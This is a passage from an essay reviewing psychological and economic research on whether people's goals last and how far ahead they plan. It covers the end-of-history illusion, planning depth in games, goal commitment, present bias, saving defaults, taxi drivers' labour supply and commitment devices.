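People may be poor judges of whether their own goals will last. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked some people how much they expected their personality, values and tastes to change over the next ten years, and asked others how much theirs had changed over the last ten. People expected less change than those ten years older reported. The two answers should roughly agree, because 35-year-olds looking forward and 45-year-olds looking back are describing the same decade of life. The researchers called the gap the end-of-history illusion, because people of all ages seemed to think they had only just become the person they would remain.

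If the illusion is real, Ana's confidence that her goals won't change is poor evidence that they won't. She would also have a reason to be wary of plans that are hard to undo, which is close to Rawls's principle of postponement.

The main criticism is that the researchers compared forecasts with memories. A 45-year-old has no record of how she would have answered at 35, so she may guess from a general belief that people mature. If she exaggerates how much she has changed, there will be a gap between remembered and predicted change even if 35-year-olds predict accurately. It can also be sensible to forecast no change, since someone who expects her values to shift but doesn't know in which direction may have no better guess than her present ones. The cleaner method is to record a person's forecast and then measure the same person ten years later.

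In the Berkeley results, the average importance of economic goals fell by only 0.16 standard deviations from age 18 to 40, so a student who predicted that her classmates as a group would hardly change would have been nearly right. She would probably have been far off if she had predicted the same about herself, because with a correlation of 0.36 and a similar spread of scores at both ages, a typical individual would have moved by about 0.9 standard deviations, some up and some down.

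### Caring about something and acting on it

A person can rate her career, her children, her friends and her music all 5 out of 5 for importance, but she has limited time to pursue them. Atherton and her colleagues make this point, and say that effort may rise with age while importance ratings fall, as people concentrate on fewer things. Someone who has meant to write a novel since she was 19 also has a stable goal by this measure, even if she has never started. How people act when a goal requires sacrifices and how stable their patience is are separate questions.

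The ratings don't distinguish final from instrumental goals either. Ana's rating for economic goals could stay the same while her final goal changed, or fall while her final goal stayed the same. Correlations of around 0.5 could therefore overstate or understate how long final goals last, and nobody has measured which is more common.

### Life goals and personal projects

Life goals are also defined broadly. Atherton and her colleagues contrast them with personal projects, the psychologist Brian Little's term for the everyday undertakings that guide what people do in their current circumstances. Having a high-status career is a life goal, while passing an exam or applying for an internship is a corresponding project. Such projects are meant to end, usually within days or weeks. When Ana passes her exam, she stops trying to pass it, but we can't infer from this whether she still wants the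 career.

A domain can therefore stay the same while every project in it changes. At 19, Ana's family goals might be to phone her grandmother and make peace with her brother. At 35, they might include reading to her four-year-old and finding a house near a school. No item is on both lists, but she could rate the importance of family at 5 both times. Someone could cite the lists as evidence that people mostly pursue short-term aims, or the ratings as evidence that goals last.

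Dunlop, Ban and McAdams (2017), in *Studying the Motivated Agent Through Time*, came closer to what people actually try to do by letting them name their own goals. They collected goals from 145 young adults three times over three years and from 163 people in midlife every year for four years. They sorted the goals by motive, such as achievement or intimacy, and by subject, such as finance, health or travel. People who named more goals of a given kind than others did were moderately likely to do so again, and the group averages for most kinds hardly changed. But "run a marathon" and "lose ten pounds" both count as health goals under this sorting. A person could have given up the first after a month, then taken up and dropped the second, and still count as consistently having health goals.

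## How far ahead do people plan, and how firmly do they keep to a goal?

Someone can rate her family 5 out of 5 at twenty and again at forty, yet rarely think about where it will be in ten years. Psychologists study how far ahead people think in daily life by interrupting them at random moments or by asking them to record their thoughts in a notebook. Researchers mostly use games and other short tasks to study how many steps ahead people plan and whether they keep to a goal when another becomes more attractive.

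### What people think about during the day

Psychologists texted 492 American adults, about half of them students, six times a day for three days, at random times between nine in the morning and nine at night. Each time, people said whether their most recent thought was about the past, the present (anything within five minutes) or the future. They could choose more than one answer, or say that the thought had nothing to do with time.

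About 30% of the 6,686 reports were about the future, often together with the present. Of these, 51% were about later the same day, 14% about more than a year away and 6% about more than ten years away. A thought could fall into several of these categories, so thoughts about more than a year away made up roughly 4% to 6% of all thoughts. At that rate, someone who answered every message would report one every three or four days. In a smaller study, 34 people answered similar questions for two weeks but had to choose a single period. They chose the present 68% of the time, the future 26% and the past 6%.

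*Frequency, Characteristics and Functions of Future-oriented Thoughts in Daily Life* (D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden, 2011) suggests a similar pattern. In this diary study, sixteen young adults, most of them students in Belgium, drew a line in a notebook whenever they thought about their own future. They drew 59 lines a day on average, or about one every 16 waking minutes, though they felt the task made them think about the future a little more than usual. Each person then described ten such thoughts over a few days. Of these 160 thoughts, 31% were about later the same day and 12% were about something more than a year away.

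If those ten thoughts were typical, each person thought about something more than a year away roughly seven times a day. But they chose which thoughts to describe and may have picked the more interesting ones. 22-year-old students also have a lot to decide about the years ahead.

The thoughts about the near and far future also had different purposes:

| | Up to a month away | More than a month away |
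|---|---|---|
| Planning an action | 63% | 21% |
| Making a decision or setting a goal | 14% | 28% |
| Reassuring oneself or feeling better | 7% | 21% |
| Daydreaming with no obvious purpose | 7% | 23% |
| Average personal importance, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The first two rows suggest that people settle general aims far in advance and work out the details later, which fits the view that they commit to plans. The next two rows give more support to the view that people mostly pursue short-term aims. Over 40% of the thoughts about the more distant future were comforting or idle, so people may have had them because of how the thoughts made them feel at the time. But that column covers only about 39 thoughts, so its percentages are imprecise.

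How often people think about a goal is also a poor measure of how much it affects them. Ana might spend an hour setting up a monthly payment into her deposit account and then hardly think about it for a year. When the American adults were thinking about the present, the description they ticked most often, 45% of the time, was that they were doing what they intended or were supposed to do. They could have formed that intention five minutes or five years earlier. These studies therefore show that people mostly think about the present and the near future, but they don't show how distant the goals are that led to what people are doing.

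### How many moves ahead people look

In a game, researchers know what the player wants and can work out the consequences of every move, which makes planning easier to measure. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a version of noughts and crosses on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns to place a piece, and the first to get four in a row wins.

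The researchers couldn't observe planning directly, so they built a computer model of a player and adjusted it until it made moves like a particular person's. The model chooses a move as follows:

1. It gives each possible position a rough score by counting patterns, such as three of its own pieces in a row with room for a fourth.
2. It takes the most promising move, considers the opponent's best replies and scores the positions that result.
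3. It updates its opinion of the move, drops continuations that look poor, and explores further from whichever line now looks best.
4. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

Someone who looks only one move ahead will often play a tempting move that lets the opponent win three moves later, while someone who looks four moves ahead will usually avoid it. The researchers find the model settings that best fit a person's choices over many positions. They then define her planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves that the model finds with those settings. The sequence includes the opponent's moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each player.

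Most people's choices fitted a planning depth of four to six moves. That is deeper than earlier studies found, and deeper than people's own descriptions of their thinking suggest. The model plans the later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers let it stop sooner, their estimates of depth fell. The change in depth with practice is therefore more reliable than the exact number of moves.

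Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. They also found that planning depth increased by a little under one move among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app in their own time.

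But planning further ahead did not always help. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned more deeply when they had more time, but they didn't play any better. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit.

People who have never played a game seem to look much less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a series of studies with 121 board games, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play some of the games for the first time. They compared the players' moves with those of two models. One evaluates only the next move and favours moves that bring it closer to winning or block the opponent. The other searches about five moves deep, like the model of experienced players. The simpler model best matched people's moves in 37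 of 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players, though deeper models did about as well towards the end of a game.

How far ahead people plan also depends on what the problem requires. In the experiment in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. Until they first had to turn back, their choices were most like those of a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. This suggests that people have no fixed limit of four, six or any other number of steps, and that someone who plans one step ahead in an unfamiliar game may plan eight ahead when she has reason to.

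### Stopping at the first large loss

People also save effort by leaving some possibilities unexplored. In a task from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), people chose a sequence of actions that brought gains and losses. They stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss, even when this badly harmed their results. This went beyond loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse person would still count the gains that came after the loss, but these people seemed not to consider them.

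Suppose Ana can either keep her job, which gives her 3 units of utility a year for four years, or retrain. If she retrains, she loses 20 units in the first year and gains 15 in each of the next three. Without discounting, retraining is worth 25 units and staying is worth 12. If she stops thinking about retraining when she reaches the first-year loss, she will stay.

A choice that looks impatient can come from an incomplete search. An economist who assumed that she had fully compared both options would conclude that her discount factor was below about 0.79 a year, even if she gave next year and the year after exactly the same weight as today. She might choose differently if a friend made her finish working through the second option.

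### How a few steps can serve a distant goal

Ana can pursue a goal ten years away without planning thousands of actions, partly because she can plan in large steps. A plan to qualify as a nurse, find a permanent post and buy a house might take a decade, but it has three steps, the same number as a plan to fill the kettle, boil it and pour the water. Planning depth is the number of steps someone plans ahead, so we can't work out their horizon from it without also knowing how long each step lasts.

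This way of dividing up the future seems to suit human limits. Lange and Kording's *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human goals as coarse-grained, dependent on context and changing over time. It suggests that people describe the world in larger units of space and time partly because they have limited attention and working memory. These are premises in an argument about how people understand causes, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly goals change.

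Ana can also judge a situation by its long-run promise. A chess player may want an open line for her rook without knowing exactly how she will use it. In the notation of the standard model, a person who looks one step ahead can calculate

U = u(x₀) + γ·V(x₁)

where V(x₁) is her estimate of everything that will follow from the situation she reaches next. Suppose that Ana can spend the evening working overtime or go to a class. Overtime is worth 3 units now and leaves her with a future worth 40. The class costs her 1 unit now and leaves her with a future worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.95 for that step, overtime scores 3 + 0.95 × 40 = 41 and the class scores −1 + 0.95 × 50 = 46.5. She goes to the class after looking only one step ahead.

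If V were perfectly accurate, she would make the same choices as someone who had planned her whole life. But V can be wrong. In the four-in-a-row experiments, the correlation between players' estimated scores for positions and the true values was only about 0.5. Phone users got somewhat better at judging positions over their first 100 games, but people don't get that much practice at choosing careers. They may have to rely on what parents, teachers and friends tell them about where a choice tends to lead. Someone who has absorbed bad advice could look short-sighted even though she cares a great deal about her life in twenty years.

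This makes it hard to use planning depth to decide between the three views of human goals. We would expect shallow planning if people wanted only short-term things, but also if they had long-term goals and a reasonable sense of which situations help them reach those goals. To tell these two cases apart, we need to see what people do when a goal they have already chosen becomes less convenient.

### Keeping to a choice when nothing depends on it

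In experiments on commitment, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Intention beyond desire*) studied how people act coherently when their desires conflict. They compared people in a navigation task with an artificial agent that always acts to maximise its expected reward. The experiments were inspired by Buridan's ass, the donkey in a thought experiment that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

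An earlier conference paper, also called *Intention beyond Desire*, lists four kinds of behaviour that appeared in people but not in the agent. They are easier to understand if we imagine Ana walking to one of two equally good cafés:

- *Sticking with a plan after a setback.* A closed road forces Ana back, so that the other café is now slightly nearer. She still goes to the first one, whereas the agent would go to whichever was now better.
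- *Avoiding temptation.* Ana can take either of two equally short routes to her café, and one passes close to the other café. She takes the route that doesn't.
- *Committing gradually.* At first, Ana's route could lead to either café, and her choice becomes clear only as she walks.
- *Planning the next thing early.* Ana decides where she will go after the café before she gets there.

The first behaviour is particularly relevant to the dispute about whether planning is just a way of maximising utility with limited time. In a simple navigation task, reconsidering should take little effort and nobody else is waiting, so even a maximiser with limited time should change course for a small gain, but people often kept to their original course.

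A defender of maximising could reply that people bring their everyday habits into the laboratory. If sticking to plans usually works well, it may not be worth learning a new habit for a task that lasts a few minutes. This is reasonable, but it still implies that people have a general habit of not reconsidering decisions, which is most of what Bratman claims about behaviour. The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence of strong commitment. When two goals are equally good, choosing the wrong one after a setback adds only a few steps. People might abandon their first goal at once if the other were worth twice as much.

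Other work suggests that commitment begins early in life and can last even when a goal becomes harder to pursue. Chu and Schulz (2022) gave adults and children aged four to six a choice between two valuable moral goals, and both groups tended to stick with their first choice even if it became more demanding. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 Chinese children aged five and six and linked this kind of persistence to long-term planning. They argue that a person can act on a plan with missing steps only if she is committed enough to hold back desires that conflict with it. If they are right, commitment saves thinking time and also allows Ana to start training as a nurse before she knows where she will work.

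### Staying when something better appears

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had people work towards a goal in small steps and repeatedly decide whether to continue or abandon their progress for an alternative, which could clearly be the better choice. The researchers say people often showed strong *perseveration*, meaning that they persisted with a goal for too long.

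Staying with a goal can be the right choice even after a better one appears. Suppose Ana earns $1.00 each time she fills a container, which takes ten turns. After seven turns, she sees an empty container that is worth $1.30 and also takes ten turns to fill. If she continues, she earns $1.00 for three more turns, or about 33 cents a turn, compared with 13 cents a turn if she switches. She should finish the first container and then start on the second.

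If she has taken only two turns, however, continuing earns her 12.5 cents for each remaining turn, so she does slightly better to switch. Staying would be perseveration only in this second case. A simple count of how often people stay would therefore exaggerate their commitment, because some of the staying would only reflect that people who are nearly finished have less left to do.

Holton and colleagues combined brain scans of 30 people with tests of 26 people who had brain damage. They argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, drives commitment to a goal, and they link commitment to changes in what people pay attention to. This may mean that committed people pay less attention to alternatives, and so may not properly consider a better one.

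Commitment to a goal may be less deliberate than the word usually suggests. A person might appear loyal to a goal because she has judged it worth keeping, or because she hasn't really noticed the alternatives. Bratman's account allows for both, since he thinks people mostly rely on habits when deciding whether to reconsider. But the reason for her loyalty affects what we should infer about her goals. If Ana considers a better job and stays where she is, that suggests she values something about her present job. We can infer very little from her staying if she never reads the advertisement.

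One way to distinguish these cases would be to point out the alternative. If people switch immediately, they had probably stayed because they weren't paying attention to it. If they still don't switch, they may value finishing what they started, or expect the alternative to be worse than it looks.

### From minutes to decades

We don't know how well these laboratory results apply to careers and families. Wei Ji Ma, a researcher on the four-in-a-row study, said in a news release published by Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. The results from the phone app partly make that connection, because people played in their own time, but they were still playing the same game.

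Laboratory experiments might underestimate how far ahead people can plan. A player has to keep possible moves in her head for a few seconds, whereas Ana can think about a career for months, write things down and talk to nurses. A college has also done some of her planning by deciding which courses she should take and in what order. The people who played four-in-a-row in the laboratory received $12 an hour however well they played, so they had little financial reason to think hard.

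Studying games might also lead us to overestimate how well people plan. A game has fixed rules, a clear winner and another round in a few minutes. Ana doesn't know what nursing will pay in fifteen years, and she may lose years before she discovers that she judged a career badly. Most people have no practice when they choose a first career or have a first child, and might rely on a rough sense of whether they are heading in the right direction. The experiments on new games may therefore be a better guide to major life decisions than the experiments on practised players.

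The general pattern of saving effort seems more likely to carry over to everyday life than the numbers. People's attention is limited there too, so they probably also ignore some unpleasant possibilities and judge many situations by rough signs of promise. But a depth of five moves has no obvious equivalent when one step can take an afternoon or three years.

Persistence is harder to extrapolate from a short experiment. Someone may keep walking to the farther café because changing direction feels awkward for a few seconds, but that feeling won't keep her in a nursing course for three years. She might get bored, fall in love, run out of money or discover that she dislikes hospitals. She would have many chances to reconsider, and much more to gain by leaving if she had chosen badly. But she would also have classmates, a timetable and perhaps a family that had rearranged its life around her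 studies. A short experiment leaves out both the reasons to quit and the support for continuing, so people could be either more or less persistent in their careers than in the experiment.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also choose the goal. A player tries to get four in a row because that wins the game, and she stops wanting it when the game ends. Her moves show how well she pursues a goal she has been given, but not whether she would have chosen it herself or would still want it next year.

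## Do people's choices about money and work serve long-term goals?

When people decide how much to save or how long to work, they use their own money and time, and the results may affect them decades later. Economists study these decisions partly to find out whether people act on their stated long-term goals. People often plan to be patient in the future but become impatient when the time comes.

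### Present bias

Economists usually describe this pattern with the beta-delta model, which adds one number to the standard model:

U = u(x₀) + β·[δ·u(x₁) + δ²·u(x₂) + … + δⁿ·u(xₙ)]

Here δ (delta) is the discount factor, which plays the same role as γ in the standard model. The new number, β (beta), multiplies the weight of everything later than the present by the same amount, whether it is a month or ten years away. The model is the standard one when β is 1 and describes a present-biased person when β is below 1.

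Suppose that Ana has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and that each dollar gives her one unit of utility:

| Ana's options | Value of the smaller sum | Value of the larger sum | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $120 in a month | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $100 |
| $100 in 12 months or $120 in 13 months | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $120 |

If she can choose again when the twelve months are up, she will take the $100 and abandon her plan. A low discount factor alone can't explain this reversal. With a β of 1 and a monthly discount factor of 0.7, the two distant sums would be worth about 1.4 and 1.2 units, so she would choose the $100 both times.

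Ana's u, β and δ stay the same throughout. Meier and Sprenger (2015) point out in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* that preferences can be stable in this sense and still be inconsistent. In the beta-delta model, Ana applies the same rule on two different dates, so her reversal is not evidence that her final goals have changed.

### Poverty, uncertainty and credit

A person without present bias could make the same pair of choices. If Ana's rent is due on Friday and she can't pay it, $100 today may be worth as much to her as $150 next month, so she chooses it over $120 next month. She has no reason to expect to be shorter of money in twelve months than in thirteen, so she chooses $120 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve.

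Doubt about whether the money will arrive can have the same effect. If Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that the payer will disappear within a month, the $120 is worth 0.8 × $120 = $96 to her, so she takes the $100 now. Both of the distant payments carry that risk, so the $100 is worth $80 and the $120 is worth $96, and she prefers to wait for the larger payment.

People may also be drawn to certainty itself. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes an experiment in which people preferred a guaranteed payment to a later one that had an 80% chance of arriving. When the sooner payment had a 50% chance and the later one a 40% chance, people looked more patient. The later payment was four-fifths as likely as the sooner one in both cases, so someone who maximised expected utility would have chosen the same way each time.

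Ana's choice may also reflect her access to credit as much as her patience. If she can borrow at 2% a month, she should choose the $120 however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 today, repay $102 next month and keep the other $18. If she can't borrow, or can only borrow at a very high rate, taking the $100 may be sensible.

### Doing dull work now or later

To avoid these problems, Augenblick and colleagues had people choose when to work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment, and the main results come from 80 of them. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and cleared rows in the computer game Tetris, and each task took about a minute. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, so their choices affected only when they worked. Nobody could borrow or save up transcriptions outside the experiment.

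The main part of the experiment worked as follows:

1. In Week 1, participants divided tasks between Weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At one rate, for example, each task they did in Week 2 spared them half a task in Week 3.
2. In Week 2, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers.
3. A computer picked one decision at random, and participants had to do the work they had chosen in it.

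In Week 1, people assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to Week 2. When Week 2 came, they cut this by about 9%, to 24.1. The same people divided sums of money between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any immediate payment in cash.

| | Money | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated β for the group | 0.974 | 0.888 |
| People with an estimated β below 0.99 | 33% | 56% |
| People with the opposite bias | 17% | 29% |

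A β of 0.888 has a modest effect. Someone dividing 50 tasks between two weeks at an even exchange rate would plan to do 25 each week, but when the first week came she would do 21 or 22 and leave the rest for later. More than a quarter of the participants moved work earlier instead, which suggests that some of the shifting was noise. The participants may also have been more patient than most people, since they had signed up to wait seven weeks for their money.

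Later research has mostly found the same difference between effort and money. Cerrone et al. (2026) describe present bias as robust for effort, but often small or statistically insignificant for money. In a working paper, Reddinger (2025) had workers split thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. Augenblick's participants knew that each decision was only one of twenty that might count, so the experiment may have understated how strongly people put off work in ordinary life.

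### Does a person's patience last?

Meier and Sprenger measured patience at a free tax-preparation centre in Boston in 2007 and again in 2008. The clients had low incomes, averaging about $16,000 a year among those who took part only in 2007. They chose between $50 and smaller, sooner payments, and one in ten received what they had chosen. Around 1,400 people gave usable answers, and the group's average patience and present bias barely changed between the two years.

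Only about 200 people gave usable answers in both years, and their choices in the two years had a correlation of around 0.5. For half of them, the monthly discount factor changed by no more than 0.025. A change of that size can be substantial over a year, since a benefit a year away keeps 74% of its weight at a monthly factor of 0.975 and 54% at 0.95.

Meier and Sprenger also had the participants' tax records. Changes in income, employment and family did not predict whose answers would change. This is some evidence against the idea that measured impatience mainly reflects a temporary shortage of money. But all the participants had low incomes, so poverty could still have made the whole group less patient than richer people.

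Other evidence on stability is mixed. In *Intra-individual stability of two survey measures on forward-looking attitude*, Preuss (2021) used Dutch and German panels to study questions about patience, impulsiveness and concern for future consequences. Answers were stable enough over the long term to treat as a lasting characteristic, and major life events had little or no effect on them. The World Bank's blog post *How stable are time preferences* describes a paper by Dean and Sautmann, based on a panel of 1,017 households, that is less reassuring about stability.

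A stable measure of patience may still apply to only part of someone's life. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that people's discount rates were remarkably stable and matched their accounts of their financial decisions, but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas. In the Berkeley experiment, present bias for money and present bias for effort were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). If Ana is impatient with money but very patient with her child, a model with one β and one δ for everything she cares about would describe her badly.

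### When unemployment benefits end

Unemployment benefits provide a test outside the laboratory, because recipients can know months ahead when the payments will end. Suppose Ana loses her job and can draw $2,000 a month for six months. If she hasn't found work by then, she will have $1,200 a month from odd jobs. In that case, she would receive $19,200 over the year, an average of $1,600 a month. To keep her spending steady, as the life-cycle model assumes people want to, she would save $400 a month while the benefits lasted.

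Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used bank records to track people's actual spending. In a 2017 draft based on nearly 200,000 accounts, they reported that spending excluding durable goods fell by 6% when people lost their jobs, stayed largely stable while they received benefits, and fell by another 13% when the benefits ran out.

An inability to borrow can't explain this on its own, because people without credit can still save. Poverty is a more plausible explanation, since a family that spends its benefits on food and rent has little to put aside. But that family will struggle even more on less money later, so it still has a reason to spread the cut over more months.

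Some people may also expect to find work before the benefits end. If Ana feels sure of having a job by spring, she has no reason to save for the summer. But most people should become less sure as the weeks pass without an offer, so they should cut their spending gradually. The bank records instead showed a sharp drop when the benefits ended.

Ganong and Noel conclude that the results fit households that are present-biased or myopic, but not rational households that are short of credit. Present bias and myopia imply different things about people's goals. A present-biased person sees the date coming but gives it too little weight, while a myopic person hasn't looked that far ahead and might act differently if reminded. We can't infer from either explanation that people don't care how their families will live in the summer.

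### Saving by default

*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) studied saving in Denmark using 41 million observations covering the whole population. It compared subsidies, which work only if people decide to save more, with automatic contributions, which go into people's accounts unless they act.

If Ana had worked out that she should save 10% of her income, and her employer began saving 2% for her, she would cut her own saving to 8%. If the government instead subsidised saving, she would reconsider the 10%. Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 85% of Danes did neither. These passive savers ignored the subsidies, but automatic contributions strongly affected how much they saved. The other 15% responded to subsidies mainly by moving money they already had into the subsidised accounts. Each dollar the government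 spent on subsidies raised total saving by only one cent.

Passive savers were the people least prepared for retirement. Some of them may have left their contributions alone because they trusted their employer to choose a sensible amount. That would be a reasonable way to pursue a long-term goal without much thought, but if they did trust the system, it did not serve them especially well.

Many American employers make use of this passivity by automatically enrolling new staff in a retirement plan. Employees stay in the plan unless they opt out. According to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, about 40% of US private-industry workers participate in such plans, and a law passed in 2022 requires most new workplace plans to use automatic enrolment.

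The effect of automatic enrolment on saving shrinks over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024) examined nine workplace plans. Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and they withdrew a large share of their savings when they left. Allowing for this, Choi, Laibson and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. Some plans also increase employees' contributions every year unless they object. This adds another 0.3% of income, and only 40% of the employees concerned accepted the first increase.

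At firms that introduced both measures at once, new employees at first seemed to save 3.5% more of their income than employees hired earlier. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that the gap fell to 0.8% when the researchers replaced optimistic assumptions with what people had actually done. On a salary of $30,000, a rise of 0.6% is $180 a year, whereas in the simplest life-cycle model someone with that salary and ten years of retirement ahead saves $6,000 a year.

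In an earlier study, *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2018) found slightly more encouraging results. Eight years after people were hired, automatic enrolment had raised their balances by 4% to 5% of their first year's pay. Withdrawals offset less of the gain among those who stayed in their jobs.

These results are evidence against the view that people want to save for old age and only fail to fill in the form, since most such people should have left the money alone once it was in the account. Some of those who withdrew it may have been present-biased again. Others had just left a job and may have needed the money for rent, which would be a good reason to use retirement savings early.

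### Taxi drivers and daily targets

New York taxi drivers can choose how many hours to work each day, and their hourly earnings vary from day to day. Someone who plans over weeks should work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones. But in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that drivers in two of their three samples worked significantly fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher.

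Among inexperienced drivers, the wage elasticity was about −1, meaning they worked roughly 1% less when hourly pay was 1% higher. We would expect this from drivers who go home when they reach a daily income target. A driver with a target of $200 works eight hours on a day that pays $25 an hour and ten hours on a day that pays $20, earning $400 over the two days. If he instead worked ten hours on the better-paid day and eight on the other, he would earn $410 for the same eighteen hours.

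Camerer and his colleagues concluded that cab drivers, or at least inexperienced ones, decide how much to work "one day at a time". Their finding became a well-known example of short-sighted behaviour. *Do NYC cab drivers quit too early when it rains?*, a post on the blog Decision Science News, notes that the paper's claims were more cautious than those of many people who cite it.

The economist Henry Farber disagreed, arguing in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* that one good or bad day makes almost no difference to a driver's wealth. The hours drivers have already worked should therefore affect their decision to stop much more than the amount they have earned.

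*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) examined every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have anticipated the higher earnings. Only about an eighth of the variation in daily pay was unexpected, so a theory about how drivers react to surprises could explain little of their behaviour. Individual drivers differed a good deal, but few worked much less when they could earn more.

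The larger dataset is better evidence about taxi drivers in general, and it suggests that strict daily targets are uncommon. But it doesn't entirely contradict the earlier finding about beginners. Farber found that new drivers who responded less to pay were more likely to quit, while those who stayed quickly learned to respond more. Experienced drivers may therefore look like good planners partly because those who responded less have quit.

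Drivers also get practice that savers don't, because they can see every few hours how well a decision turned out, whereas most people retire only once. And a driver who works late on a busy Friday has planned only a few days or weeks ahead, which is much shorter than pursuing a goal for thirty years. The taxi studies are better evidence of whether people look past the end of the day than of whether they have lasting final goals, since even a driver with a strict daily target might be saving all the money for his daughter's education.

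### Choosing to be tied

If Ana foresees that she will spend her savings, she may want to make them harder to spend. Economists call an arrangement that does this a commitment device. In the beta-delta model, someone with a β of 1 has no use for one, because she expects to follow her plan anyway. A present-biased person who doesn't expect to change her mind won't want one either.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. They then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a commitment device, an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or savings amount they had set in advance. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to do so, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their own impatience.

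Some women may have wanted a locked account in their own name to keep money from their husbands. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. These women might have saved just as patiently without it if their husbands had left their money alone.

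Augenblick and his colleagues tested commitment more directly in Week 4 by letting participants make it likely that their advance decisions about work would count, instead of the ones they would make on the day. When this was free, 59% accepted. Earlier in the study, those who accepted had chosen an average of 3.6 fewer tasks on the day than in advance, compared with 0.9 fewer for those who refused. This link matters because other explanations for putting off work, such as an unexpectedly busy week, give people no obvious reason to restrict themselves in advance.

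But 91% preferred to stay flexible if commitment cost them 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since it isn't clear how much commitment should have been worth to them. On the day, people changed their choices by an average of only two or three tasks, or a couple of minutes' work. Someone who wouldn't pay a quarter to avoid that might still pay a lot to protect her retirement savings.

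Commitment devices can also harm the people who use them. *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine trial, in which clients promised to save in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. People offered this account saved much more in the bank on average. But a client who overestimates how much she can save each month may have to pay the penalty and end up worse off than if she had never signed up.

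### Is there a planner inside?

Many economists interpret these results as lapses from a long-term goal that the person really has. On this view, Ana wants to save for her old age, but inattention and temptation sometimes stop her. An economist can try to work out what she would have chosen without them. In the beta-delta model, the economist would raise β to 1 and keep the other parameters fixed, so the $120 would count as what Ana wanted all along.

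Economists do this for a practical reason. They want to judge people's welfare without imposing their own values, but people's choices change with details that don't seem relevant (Thoma 2020). If Ana's choices contradict each other, a government that wants to respect them needs a way to decide which to follow.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject this approach. They argue that it implicitly treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no good psychological or philosophical grounds for believing that such an agent exists. Not everyone who talks about correcting preferences accepts this whole picture. In a later reply, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their critics, doesn't fully endorse the approach.

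Ana's choice between $100 and $120 supports the objection. When she takes the $100, she knows that $120 is more and how long a month is, so correcting her facts and arithmetic wouldn't change her choice. We could call it a mistake only by assuming that good reasoning ignores how close a reward is. Rawls does think so, but as a principle of rational choice, which doesn't establish what Ana actually wants.

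Supporters of the first interpretation can point to commitment devices, which people use to restrain their own impatience. This is better evidence than an economist's opinion about what someone should want, but it depends on when the person gets to choose. Ana might pay in January to lock her savings until December, and in November she might pay just as much to unlock them. The lock shows that she foresaw a conflict and chose first. It doesn't show that her preference in January is more truly her own than her preference in November.

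She prefers the $120 in every month before the money becomes available and changes her mind only at the last moment. That consistency is a reason to trust her plan, especially if she regrets breaking it. But preferences formed in advance can also be wrong. Someone might plan for months to spend her holiday in museums, then discover on the first morning that she would much rather be on the beach.

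*The econ within or the econ above* defends corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent who reasons perfectly. It relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If Ana intends to save and also intends to spend the same money, she has to change at least one of those intentions. But as with her circular preferences about homes, she could become consistent in more than one way, including by always taking the $100.

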